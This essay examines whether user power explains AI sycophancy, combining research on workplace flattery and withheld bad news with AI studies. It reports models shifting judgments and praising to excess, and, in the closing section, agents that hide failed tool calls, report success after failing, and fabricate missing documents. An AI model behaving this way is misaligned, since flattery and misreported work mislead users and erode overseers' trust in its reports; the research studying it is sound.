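# Unequal Power Between User and Assistant as a Cause of AI Sycophancy

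## What is sycophancy, and what power does a user have over an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. They tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026) give the example of a user who asks what the evidence says about intermittent fasting. If the user adds that the practice has a lot of scientific backing, the assistant replies that the evidence is encouraging, with benefits for weight and metabolism. If the user instead mentions having read that fasting is mostly a fad, the assistant supports that doubt, saying that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary dieting.

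Both replies could be true. Fasting could help people lose weight and still do no better than any other diet, so each reply might fairly report part of the evidence. The user's hint determined which part the assistant reported, and someone who saw only one of the two conversations couldn't tell.

Staff often agree with their manager in much the same way, apparently because the manager controls their pay and prospects. An assistant has no pay or prospects for a user to control. Whether unequal power also explains its agreement depends on what counts as sycophancy and what a user can do to the assistant.

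### Judgments, praise and manners

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a person more than the evidence or the merits warrant. Dictionaries add a motive, self-interest, and a target, people with power or status. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that recent AI research has largely dropped the motive, because researchers can rarely observe what a model intends. Dropping the target also helps, because if sycophancy meant flattering the powerful, power would be part of the definition and we couldn't test whether it is a cause.

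The looser definition covers many behaviours. Of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. Model rankings also differ between benchmarks. SycEval tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, while ELEPHANT tests validation and framing in personal advice. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval but the least on ELEPHANT.

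The fasting replies are a case of shifted judgment. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) describes this as support for a factual claim that changes with the user's apparent opinion, beyond any change due to new evidence the user has offered. Changes due to evidence are excluded because a user's good argument ought to affect the answer.

Excess praise is separate from agreement, since a model can disagree with people while calling them brilliant, or agree without complimenting them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures it by scoring how much praise a response contains and subtracting an estimate of how much is warranted, with a minimum of zero. More praise is warranted the further a contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user. Strong encouragement is therefore warranted for a five-year-old who solves a sum, but "Great work!"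 is not warranted for an engineer who solves a similar one. By this measure, GPT-5.4 praised to excess in 15.1% of its responses and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate also varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised to excess in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of convention, though. Two veteran schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, agreed moderately with each other about what was excessive (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers (0.45).

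Courteous disagreement is neither of these, but an evaluation can easily count it as one. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who likes a poem and asks an assistant for its opinion. The assistant would otherwise judge the poem bad. It can say that it sees the poem's appeal but finds important flaws, or it can call the poem bad and the user wrong to like it. Both answers keep the assistant's judgment, which it could also abandon, either warmly or curtly. Psychologists call the warmer manner conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows the speaker has taken in another view, even if they still reject it.

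Isley and colleagues examined whether existing tests confuse sycophancy with receptiveness. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, chose cases where the top human comment said yes, and had a language model rewrite those comments more receptively. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on standard measures of social sycophancy, such as validation and indirectness. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect little more than courtesy. In an experiment with 200 participants, the receptive versions of human comments were rated 1.5 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and even participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred them. Receptive rewrites of model-written answers, which were fairly courteous to begin with, gained only 0.13 points.

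Their own measure excludes tone. They present a quarrel once in the asker's voice and once in a neutral third person, then check whether the model blames the asker less in the first version. A score of 0.5 means the voice makes no difference on balance. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Changing the tone can still change the judgment, since a plain instruction to be more receptive moved Claude from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answer first and rephrased it afterwards, receptiveness rose and the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. These results cover one cue in one kind of question, and may not hold when the same models are given a hint about fasting.

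### How an assistant is made

An assistant starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a developer trains to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The model learns facts and languages from that text, as well as how people address doctors, judges and bosses. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers.

Preference training comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, called the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

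In practice, developers mix several signals, and human ratings need not dominate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules, and whether users like the answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also has its model, Claude, criticise and revise its own answers against a written "constitution".

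A model's weights are ordinarily fixed once it is deployed, so a conversation does not change them. A user's thumbs-down changes the model only if the developer collects it and trains on it.

### Who depends on whom

The sociologist Richard Emerson thought it a mistake to speak of powerful people. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so power, Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued, belongs to the relation. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

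P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A when B strongly wants something A controls, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. An employee with other job offers depends less on their current employer, so the employer has less power over them. Usually each side depends on the other to some degree, and power is unequal when one side depends more.

Emerson's equation gives the amount of power, and *The Bases of Social Power*, by the psychologists French and Raven (1959), classifies its sources. It distinguishes five: reward (the ability to grant benefits), coercion (the ability to impose punishments), legitimacy (an accepted right to direct someone), expertise (knowledge of the subject), and referent power (the pull of a person one identifies with or wants to resemble). In a formal organisation, legitimacy comes mostly from rank, a recognised position in a hierarchy, regardless of who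 holds it. Expertise tends to give influence only within the expert's subject. French and Raven mention eminent physicists who had painfully discovered that their authority did not extend to international politics.

Three parties have some power over an assistant. The user talks to it, the operator builds it into a product and writes its standing instructions, and the developer trains it. Anthropic calls all three Claude's "principals". OpenAI assigns every instruction a level of authority, with a small set of rules at the top that neither users nor operators can override.

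| Basis of power | User | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Gives a thumbs-up, keeps using the product | Pays for the model | Chooses what training rewards, and how heavily |
| Coercion | Gives a thumbs-down, leaves | Switches to a rival model | Trains a behaviour away, withdraws the model |
| Legitimacy (rank) | Gives instructions within limits that others set | Sets standing instructions for the product | Sets rules that bind everyone else |
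| Expertise | Knows, or claims to know, the subject | Knows the product and its customers | Knows how the model behaves |
| Personal appeal | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart | Writes the character that training aims at |

French and Raven's bases of power fit this relationship only loosely, because they defined each base by what the influenced person perceives, and it is doubtful that a model perceives anything of the kind. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) add that a chat with an assistant has no universally recognised hierarchy, only a functional dependence in which the user controls the prompts.

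A single user can, at most, instruct the assistant, rate it and stop using it. Instructions affect the answer immediately. Ratings and departures affect the company, but only slightly, because a company with many customers hardly depends on any one of them. The user may well depend more on the company, if they can no longer do the work alone. Users have more influence as a group. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company shapes its answers to keep users who would leave if they became convinced that the assistant is less reliable than advertised.

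Only the developer can change the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the new model flattered people noticeably more. Users supplied the ratings, but OpenAI decided to use them and how much weight to give them, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone can download and retrain one, and whoever does so takes over the developer's power.

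### Three explanations and what each predicts

The approval account holds that models agree with users because training rewards what users and raters approve of. The power here is reward power, which many people exercised during training, before the conversation began. Because training rewarded pleasing whoever was asking, this account predicts that models will agree with everyone, whether intern or chief executive.

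According to the imitation account, models agree with users because they learn from text in which people often defer to their superiors. This account predicts that agreement rises with the speaker's rank, even when the rank brings no knowledge and no power over the model. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Six models played pairs such as principal and teacher, and in every model the higher-ranking character persuaded the other more often, by between 1.6 and 6.4 percentage points. However, those models were acting out two characters, which differs from an assistant answering a user.

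The evidence account explains sycophancy without relying on unequal power. It holds that models treat a user's statement as evidence and give it too much weight. It predicts that they will defer to any source that looks credible, most of all when they are unsure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows why uncertainty should matter. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a source that is right 70% of the time contradicts the model. The model should divide the odds it gives its own answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If it began 60% confident, its confidence should fall to 39% and it should switch answers, but if it began 95% confident, it should still be 89% confident and keep its answer. On this account, a model is sycophantic when it shifts toward the user's view more than Bayes' rule justifies.

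Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this account on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied who made it. A claim from an apparently credible outside source changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did, and the effect grew with the source's stated record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. A simple wish to please the user is hard to reconcile with these results. However, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. This fits the account less well, and approval or imitation might explain the difference.

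Models that deferred more to users were also more open to correction. In a test where half the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5, which was even-handed about Reddit quarrels, adopted 78% and 98%. In two small open-weight models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models then gave way to users less, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources.

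French and Raven expected conformity based on reward or coercion to depend on being watched. For example, a worker who speeds up only for the supervisor slows down when the supervisor leaves. In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief swayed the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, although an assistant seeking the user's approval should have behaved differently when the user could not see its answer. Approval could still explain the result, because French and Raven also allowed that behaviour that begins with rewards may eventually persist without them. A model that training has already shaped to agree would then keep agreeing even when the user cannot see the answer.

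## How do subordinates flatter superiors, and does it pay?

An employee who praises a manager's plan may be hoping for a promotion. Psychologists use the term ingratiation for behaviour that aims to win the favour of someone who controls rewards. Unlike sycophancy, ingratiation is defined by its motive, so an accurate compliment from someone who wants a raise is ingratiation but not sycophancy.

### Four tactics and what they earn

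In *Ingratiation* (1964), the psychologist Edward E. Jones described four tactics: praise, agreement, favours and self-presentation (managing the impression one makes). Agreement, or opinion conformity, includes voicing a superior's view regardless of one's own. People may use these tactics to gain something or only to stay out of trouble, as when an employee agrees because open disagreement could bring a penalty.

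Flattery works less well when the target notices it, so skilled flatterers disguise it. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, they agree with a powerful person on important issues and disagree on minor ones. They also praise things the person wants approval for but feels unsure about. Someone who only counted an employee's disagreements with the boss could therefore mistake a flatterer for an independent thinker.

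Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) pooled earlier studies to measure how well the tactics work. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a 2014 forum post, lists the effect sizes Gordon found across 69 studies. Each effect size is the difference between people who used a tactic and people who did not, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Tactic | Workplace example | Effect size (d) |
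|---|---|---|
| Praise | Telling the boss that their talk was the best of the conference | 0.31 |
| Agreement | Backing the boss's choice of supplier after privately preferring another | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | Playing down one's own part in a success while the boss is listening | 0.15 |
| Favours | Offering to collect the boss's car from the garage | 0.05 |

These effects are small. At d = 0.31, the average flatterer does better than about 62% of people who don't flatter. At d = 0.05 the figure is 52%, where 50% would mean no effect. The average for self-presentation combines a large effect for modesty (0.77) with a negative one for self-promotion (-0.17). Gordon also found that ingratiation did more to make people liked than to improve their performance evaluations.

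Praise was the most effective tactic whether people used it on superiors, equals or subordinates, but its advantage was largest with superiors. Between equals, agreement worked almost as well as praise, and the other tactics were not much less effective.

It is less clear that ingratiation helps people in real jobs. Laboratory studies found much larger effects than workplace studies, where the average effect was negative. In the discussion below the forum post, its author points out that the setting stopped mattering once Gordon accounted for how transparent the ingratiation was. Perhaps people who work together every day are better at noticing it. However, the same post reports a later review of 23 studies, by Higgins and colleagues (2003), that found a correlation of 0.23 between ingratiation and career success. This is nearly as high as the correlation for rational argument (0.26), but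 it accounts for only about 5% of the differences in career success between people. Popular employees may also have little to gain, since three studies by Koopman, Matta and colleagues (2015) found that ingratiation did not improve their relationships with their supervisors.

The rewards of flattery may be greater near the top of a company. Westphal and Stern (2006, cited in Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval's 2012 paper *Ingratiation and Favoritism*) found in survey data from Forbes 500 companies that managers used ingratiation as a substitute for elite credentials in obtaining board seats. Recommendations may be one route to those seats. Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, writing for LSE Business Review, found that chief executives were more likely to recommend managers for prestigious board positions if those managers flattered them.

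Surveys can't easily separate flattery from other things that might get a manager promoted. Robin and colleagues avoided this problem by setting up a small hierarchy in a laboratory. Participants first gave their opinions on four topics in art and public policy. Three workers then performed a task, and a manager who could see both their results and their opinions decided how to divide unequal payments among them. The topics had no bearing on the task, unlike in Prendergast's (1993) model of "yes men", where workers tell the boss what he or she wants to hear about the work itself.

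In one version of the experiment, workers could change their stated opinions after learning the manager's, and a majority did. Some people may just like to agree, so Robin and colleagues ran another version in which chance decided the payments. Workers still conformed somewhat, but the comparison showed that most of the conformity in the first version was strategic. Workers who had performed worse conformed more, apparently to compensate. Workers also conformed less on opinions they cared about. Most managers rewarded performance, but having opinions close to the manager's also improved a worker's chances.

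### Why the target misses what onlookers see

People have little reason to examine flattery of themselves closely, because compliments are pleasant to hear and match the favourable view that most people already have of themselves. Onlookers get none of the pleasure and are more likely to notice what the flatterer stands to gain. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) takes this explanation partly from Roos Vonk's 2002 work on how targets interpret flattery. A meta-analysis, *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017), found a similar gap in job interviews, where candidates' efforts to impress had more effect on the interviewer's ratings than on an observer's.

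Across five experiments in *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998), participants found someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates extremely dislikeable and "slimy". The pleasantness towards superiors made them suspect an ulterior motive, and the unpleasantness towards subordinates confirmed it. Onlookers may also see flattery that isn't there. In one of the experiments, they wrongly perceived a person as more likeable towards superiors, so their suspicion is a poor measure of how much flattery actually occurs.

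Powerful people are sometimes suspicious of praise. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) made 121 students the boss, subordinate or equal of a fictitious partner. Each student wrote a short essay comparing their personality to an animal's, and the "partner" praised it. The students then rated possible reasons for the praise, both internal, such as their own creativity, and external, such as the partner's wish to be liked. Bosses leaned towards the external reasons more than subordinates or equals did. In a second experiment, bosses also discounted neutral feedback more than others did, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to disregard what other people think. However, these students were bosses only for the length of an experiment and had no working relationship with the person who praised them.

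Seeing through flattery doesn't cancel its effect. According to the American Marketing Association's summary of Chan and Sengupta (2010), people who consciously corrected for insincere flattery still had a more favourable implicit attitude towards the flatterer, and this attitude influenced what followed more than their stated one did. Similarly, managers in Robin and colleagues' experiment gave less weight to agreement when they knew that workers could have changed their opinions to match, but still rewarded it. Warning users that an assistant tends to flatter may therefore only partly help.

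### What onlookers think of a leader who rewards flattery

Rogers and colleagues asked 105 professionals in Singapore whether they had seen anyone flatter their supervisor. Of the 72 who had, 39% had also seen the supervisor grant the flatterer a favour, often a raise or help with a promotion. The researchers then ran seven main studies on how other people view such favours.

In the first study, 181 academics read about a doctoral student who flattered a senior professor and asked for a good word with a hiring committee. They rated a professor who agreed as more naive than one who refused (2.44 against 1.91 on a seven-point scale) and less competent, but warmer. They also rated academia as a whole as less fair when the professor agreed. In the second, a laboratory study, 164 participants saw messages in which a supposed competitor flattered the experimenter and asked for tips. When the experimenter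 obliged, participants again saw naivety and unfairness and were less willing to take part in another study with that experimenter, but they did not rate the experimenter as less competent.

The third study asked 124 business students about real supervisors. The more a supervisor rewarded flattery, the more naive and less competent the students thought them, and the students no longer saw them as warmer. Newcomers may be more forgiving than people who know the boss. In a separate experiment, described in Fortune (2016) by one of its researchers, people new to a job thought better of a supervisor after watching an employee flatter them. The flattery made almost no difference if the supervisor had already made a good impression by being friendly.

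In their fourth study, Rogers and colleagues tested whether people object to flattery in particular or to any unfair favour. They had 802 employees imagine their own boss helping a flatterer, a nephew, a well-qualified candidate, or someone who had merely asked. Favours for flatterers and for nephews did similar damage to the organisation's reputation for fairness. But helping a flatterer raised the boss's naivety rating from 1.80 to 3.33, while the rise for helping a nephew, from 1.96 to 2.31, was not significant. People seem to assume that a boss who helps a flatterer, unlike one who helps a relative, doesn't realise what is going on.

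The other three studies tested what makes the damage larger or smaller. Among 590 employees, rewarding excessive praise hurt a leader's reputation more than rewarding praise for a real success. In an online task with 464 participants, an evaluator either promoted an average performer who had flattered them or refused to. Participants who lost their own chance of promotion when the flatterer was promoted signed up for 6.9 further studies with that evaluator, compared with 8.5 when the evaluator refused. Participants with nothing at stake signed up for about the same number either way. In the last study, 317 employees imagined that their boss either took the flattery at face value or remarked that the flatterer had ignored them before the boss was promoted. The remark made a boss who then refused the favour look less naive, but it made little difference for a boss who granted it.

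These ratings came from onlookers and don't show that the leaders were fooled. Most of the naivety ratings were below the middle of the scale, even for leaders who granted the favour. Still, the risk of looking gullible gives a leader some reason to resist flattery when others are watching. A user who chats privately with an assistant doesn't have that reason, because no one else is watching.

### What flattery costs the flatterer

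Keeves and colleagues found that managers who ingratiated themselves with their chief executive tended to resent the chief executive for it. They offer three reasons why flattery threatens managers' good opinion of themselves: exaggerated praise involves some deceit, it is an act of submission, and most people would rather succeed through talent or hard work. In their account, managers blame the chief executive for this threat.

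Some of these managers later criticized the chief executive to journalists. Since journalists usually don't name their sources, a chief executive may not know that the criticism comes from people who offer praise in person. Keeves and colleagues warn that leaders may therefore overestimate their managers' support.

Researchers can look for a similar gap in what a language model says without assuming that it feels resentment. They can ask it to assess the same plan twice, once for the plan's author and once for someone else, and check whether the second assessment is harsher.

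### When people flatter most

People have more reason to flatter someone they depend on for something they want. In Robin and colleagues' experiment, the low-performing workers were in this position because they had little chance of earning the larger payment on merit. Consistent with this, workers conformed less when chance decided the payments and the manager's favour was worth nothing. To check for the same pattern in a model, one could keep the question and the user's opinion fixed and vary only what the user controls. For instance, one user's rating might count towards the model's training while another's is thrown away. A model that behaves like a dependent employee should agree more with the first user. Shapira and colleagues ran a related test, comparing answers the user would see with answers only a grader would see, and found little difference.

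Flattery also works better where performance is hard to measure. When Robin and colleagues made the measure of performance less noisy, managers gave it more weight relative to agreement. Managers did the same when their own pay depended on the workers' output, but in that case the workers conformed as much as before, so a fairer boss may not be enough to stop employees from flattering. If AI sycophancy follows the same pattern, models should praise and agree more on essays or moral questions than on problems with checkable answers. Consistent with this, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that excess praise from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more common in moral reasoning than in chemistry. For agreement, however, the evidence account predicts much the same thing, because a model is probably less sure of its answer when nobody can check it. A fair test would have to compare checkable and uncheckable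 questions on which the model is equally confident.

People also flatter more when the target is receptive. The workers in the experiment kept conforming because they learned that a significant share of managers rewarded it, and a fee for changing their opinion discouraged them from conforming. Rogers and colleagues suggest that a leader who seems naive may attract still more flattery, but they did not test this. To test a model, some users could respond warmly to praise early in a conversation and others to criticism, and then both groups could ask the same unrelated question. If the model agreed more with the users who enjoyed praise, that would suggest it is sensitive to receptiveness too. The users should show their preference only through their reactions, because a model that becomes blunter after a request for bluntness may just be following instructions.

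## How is bad news kept from leaders, and do AI agents keep it from users?

Flattery gives a superior too much good news, but a superior can also be misinformed because nobody passes on the bad news. For example, an engineer who knows that a product will miss its launch date can simply leave the date out of the weekly report. Such an omission is harder to notice than flattery because there is no suspicious compliment to examine. Researchers call information that passes from subordinates to superiors "upward communication."

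A similar problem arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as file readers and web search. The user often reads only the agent's final report. If the agent couldn't open a file and doesn't mention it, the user has no easy way to find out.

### Bad news between strangers

People hold back bad news even from someone who has no power over them. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment by Rosen and Tesser (1970) that made this known. While each participant worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home for some good news or, in other trials, some bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the absent participant arrived. Of the 36 participants, 35 told the actor about the message. 82% mentioned that the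 news was good when it was, but only 26% mentioned that it was bad, even after the actor asked whether there was anything else.

Psychologists call this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. A follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee (1972) found that people were less willing to tell bad news to the person it affected than to someone else. Two actors left a waiting room, and a call then came with news for one of them. When the other actor came back first, 85% of participants explained that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the person concerned came back first, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news.

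People can hold back bad news even from someone they never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) tested this by leaving postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People who found the cards returned more of those with good news for the recipient, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

Tesser and Rosen later listed several possible reasons for withholding bad news, including guilt, the wish not to spoil someone's mood, and the fear that the recipient will think badly of the messenger. That fear has some basis. In one experiment described in The Psychologist, participants imagined getting a skin biopsy result with two nurses present. When the news was bad, they felt less liking for the nurse who delivered it, but didn't like the nurse who was there to book the next appointment any less.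 Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether messengers mainly want to protect themselves or the recipient.

People in companies would therefore withhold some bad news even if they all had the same rank. To show that power matters, researchers have to find that people withhold more from a boss than from an equal, and the MUM experiments did not compare the two.

A clear duty to report may also overcome the reluctance to pass on bad news. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to relay budget decisions to the supervisors below them. The students could use a memo, a telephone call or a meeting, and for bad news they chose the meeting significantly more often than the alternatives. Head and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the students' managerial role and the explicit instruction to pass the news on may explain the difference from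 earlier experiments. But the students were giving the news to subordinates, who could not punish them for it.

### Ambition, trust and silence at work

Studies disagree on whether ambitious employees distort their reports to superiors more than others do. Read (1962) found that they do, but Hubbell's review of this research, *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?* (2000), notes that Gaines (1980) found the opposite. Hubbell attributes the conflict to measurement, because Read looked at distortion in general while Gaines distinguished several kinds of message. In an earlier test by Hubbell, ambitious people tended to choose truthful messages more often than unambitious ones, which partly supports Gaines. Ambition could plausibly work in either direction, since an employee who wants a promotion has a reason to hide problems from the person who decides on it, but can also get ahead by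 giving the boss reliable reports.

The findings on trust are more consistent. Hubbell reports that people who trust their superior choose more truthful messages, and that people withhold more when trust is low. These are largely associations, though, and hearing the truth may also make a superior easier to trust.

Reports to a boss are often selective rather than false. O'Reilly and Roberts (1974) found in experiments that subordinates tended to pass favourable information upward. Hubbell distinguishes four ways to deceive a superior: leaving out relevant facts, falsifying them, being vague, and changing the subject. Asked about the launch, the engineer could describe only the parts that are on schedule, deny the delay, call the timetable "ambitious", or talk about the marketing plan. Only the denial has to be untrue, so a manager who checks reports for false statements would miss the rest.

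Most employees seem to have kept quiet about a problem at work at some point. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from a range of industries, and 85% had done so at least once, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light, and the hierarchy itself came up in about a fifth of the cases.

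This fear can take hold even when a boss has never punished anyone. Detert and Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), examined beliefs that employees take for granted, such as that one should never embarrass the boss in public or go over the boss's head. People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent. Employees can bring such beliefs from earlier jobs or draw them from general ideas about authority, so even a tolerant manager may hear little bad news. If the imitation account is right, language models could have picked up the same unwritten rules.

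### How leaders discourage bad news

Leaders sometimes cause the silence themselves by not asking. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) found that managers who doubted their own ability to do the job asked for less input, and that their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, people who had been led to doubt their managerial ability also gave harsher judgments of an employee who spoke up. The paper traces this to defensiveness. The managers who most need to hear about problems may therefore discourage such reports the most.

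Feeling powerful can also keep leaders from hearing or using advice. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick found that leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation. Their teams saw them as less open, communicated less freely and performed worse. In *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues surveyed professionals and ran experiments that varied how powerful people felt. More powerful people were surer of their own judgment and took less advice, and their final estimates tended to be less accurate.

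Leaders can also set an example by withholding information themselves. Hubbell describes a study by Fulk and Mani (1986) in which superiors who kept information from their subordinates got more distorted and incomplete reports in return.

Some of this also applies to a person using an AI agent. The user can decide whether to ask about problems and whether the required answer format leaves room to mention them.

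### How warnings get lost between levels

In a large organisation, a warning usually passes through several people before it reaches the top. If each of n levels passes it on with probability p, independently of the others, it arrives with probability pⁿ. Suppose there are four levels and p is 0.8:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a company can lose most of its warnings even if each manager passes on the great majority. For 80% of warnings to reach the top, each level would have to pass on about 95% of those it receives.

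Softening a warning can have a similar effect to withholding it, even when each manager softens it only slightly. If managers at all four levels pass the warning on but each reduces the stated risk by a fifth, the chief executive hears that the chance of missing the launch date is about 20%, not 50%.

Losses like these also change what a leader should conclude from hearing nothing. Suppose the chief executive thinks there is a 30% chance that a project is in trouble, and that staff never raise false alarms. If a warning would arrive only 41% of the time, silence should lower the estimate to about 20%:

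(0.3 × 0.59) / (0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20

With a single level between them, silence would lower it to about 8%. A second, independent route to the top would raise the chance of hearing a warning from 41% to about 65%. But the gain is smaller if people on both routes fear the same chief executive, because the routes are then not independent.

The calculation assumes that p stays the same regardless of the number of levels. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued that p should rise as levels are added, because managers can risk forwarding doubtful proposals when their superiors will check them again. Organisational psychologists expected p to fall, because managers in a taller hierarchy have more superiors to fear and less influence over the result.

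*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) tested these predictions in a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. Any employee could submit an idea online, and a local middle manager decided whether to pass it to senior managers. If the manager considered it irrelevant, nobody looked at it again. Across 9,765 ideas, managers in the more hierarchical parts of the company passed fewer upward. When the same managers judged whether an idea was useful locally, where they and their peers had the final say, hierarchy made no visible difference. This suggests that managers in more hierarchical units are reluctant to send ideas up, rather than more critical of ideas in general.

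Reitzig and Maciejovsky measured hierarchy for whole business units, and the company had only three main ones, so other differences between the units could explain part of the result. The employees were also submitting suggestions, which are easier to pass on than admissions of failure. Still, if p falls as hierarchies grow taller, the simple calculation understates the losses. With p at 0.7 per level, only 24% of warnings would get through four levels.

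Reitzig and Maciejovsky also ran a laboratory experiment to find out why managers hold back. Participants became much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism for a bad idea seemed to play only a minor role. The feeling that speaking up is pointless also results from unequal power, since the superior makes the decision, but it doesn't lead to the same behaviour as fear, because someone who has given up on influencing the boss has no particular reason to flatter them. This feeling is also unlikely to explain what AI models do, because a deployed model ordinarily can't learn from past users that its warnings achieve nothing.

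### Agents that report success after failing

With a single AI agent there is only one level between the work and the person in charge. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether bad news gets through it. They treat the user as the superior and the agent as the subordinate, and they define "agentic upward deception" by comparing the agent's final report with the full record of what it did:

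Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

Here Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't, so the inequality holds only when someone reading the report would think the task had succeeded and someone reading the record would see that it had failed. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

The researchers used language models to help write 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and designed them so that the agent could not complete them as instructed. For example, some file-reading tools returned errors, and some documents didn't exist. The instructions were ordinary requests. The researchers removed any wording that pressed the agent to succeed or warned it against making things up. They then tested 11 models on the tasks and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer disclosed the problem.

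| Task | What counted as deception | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a file, with the reading tool disabled | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| Answer from a file that lacks the information | Answering without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| Answer from an unreadable file that sits beside a similarly named readable one | Using the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
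| Download a document without a download tool, then do a second task | Not mentioning the failed download | 72.0% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus) |
| Download a document that doesn't exist, then do a second task | Not mentioning the failed download | About 60% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus) |

In the first task, the agents disclosed the failure 37.5% of the time on average, which is slightly lower than the chance of a warning getting through four levels of management in the invented company above.

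Some agents went further and wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real. On average this happened in 22% of cases when the agent had no download tool and about 45% when the document didn't exist. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its answer, or the file itself, gave any hint that the contents were synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but consistently labelled it as one, so those cases counted as honest. The researchers think its developer's measures against deception probably explain the labelling. Even so, GPT-5 failed to mention the missing download in 72.5% of cases when the document was real.

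GPT-5 was the judge as well as one of the models tested, so its own scores deserve some caution. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and these rates may not hold for newer ones.

Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models with high rates. Many of the file-reading tasks had required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Removing that requirement cut the rate of undisclosed failures from 87.5% to 47.5% in DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% in Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% in GLM-4.5. A user who insists on a fixed format may thus discourage bad news without knowing it, like a manager whose report template has no space for problems. When the researchers dropped the second task and asked only for the download, two of the models admitted failure noticeably more often, but none of the three fabricated fewer files.

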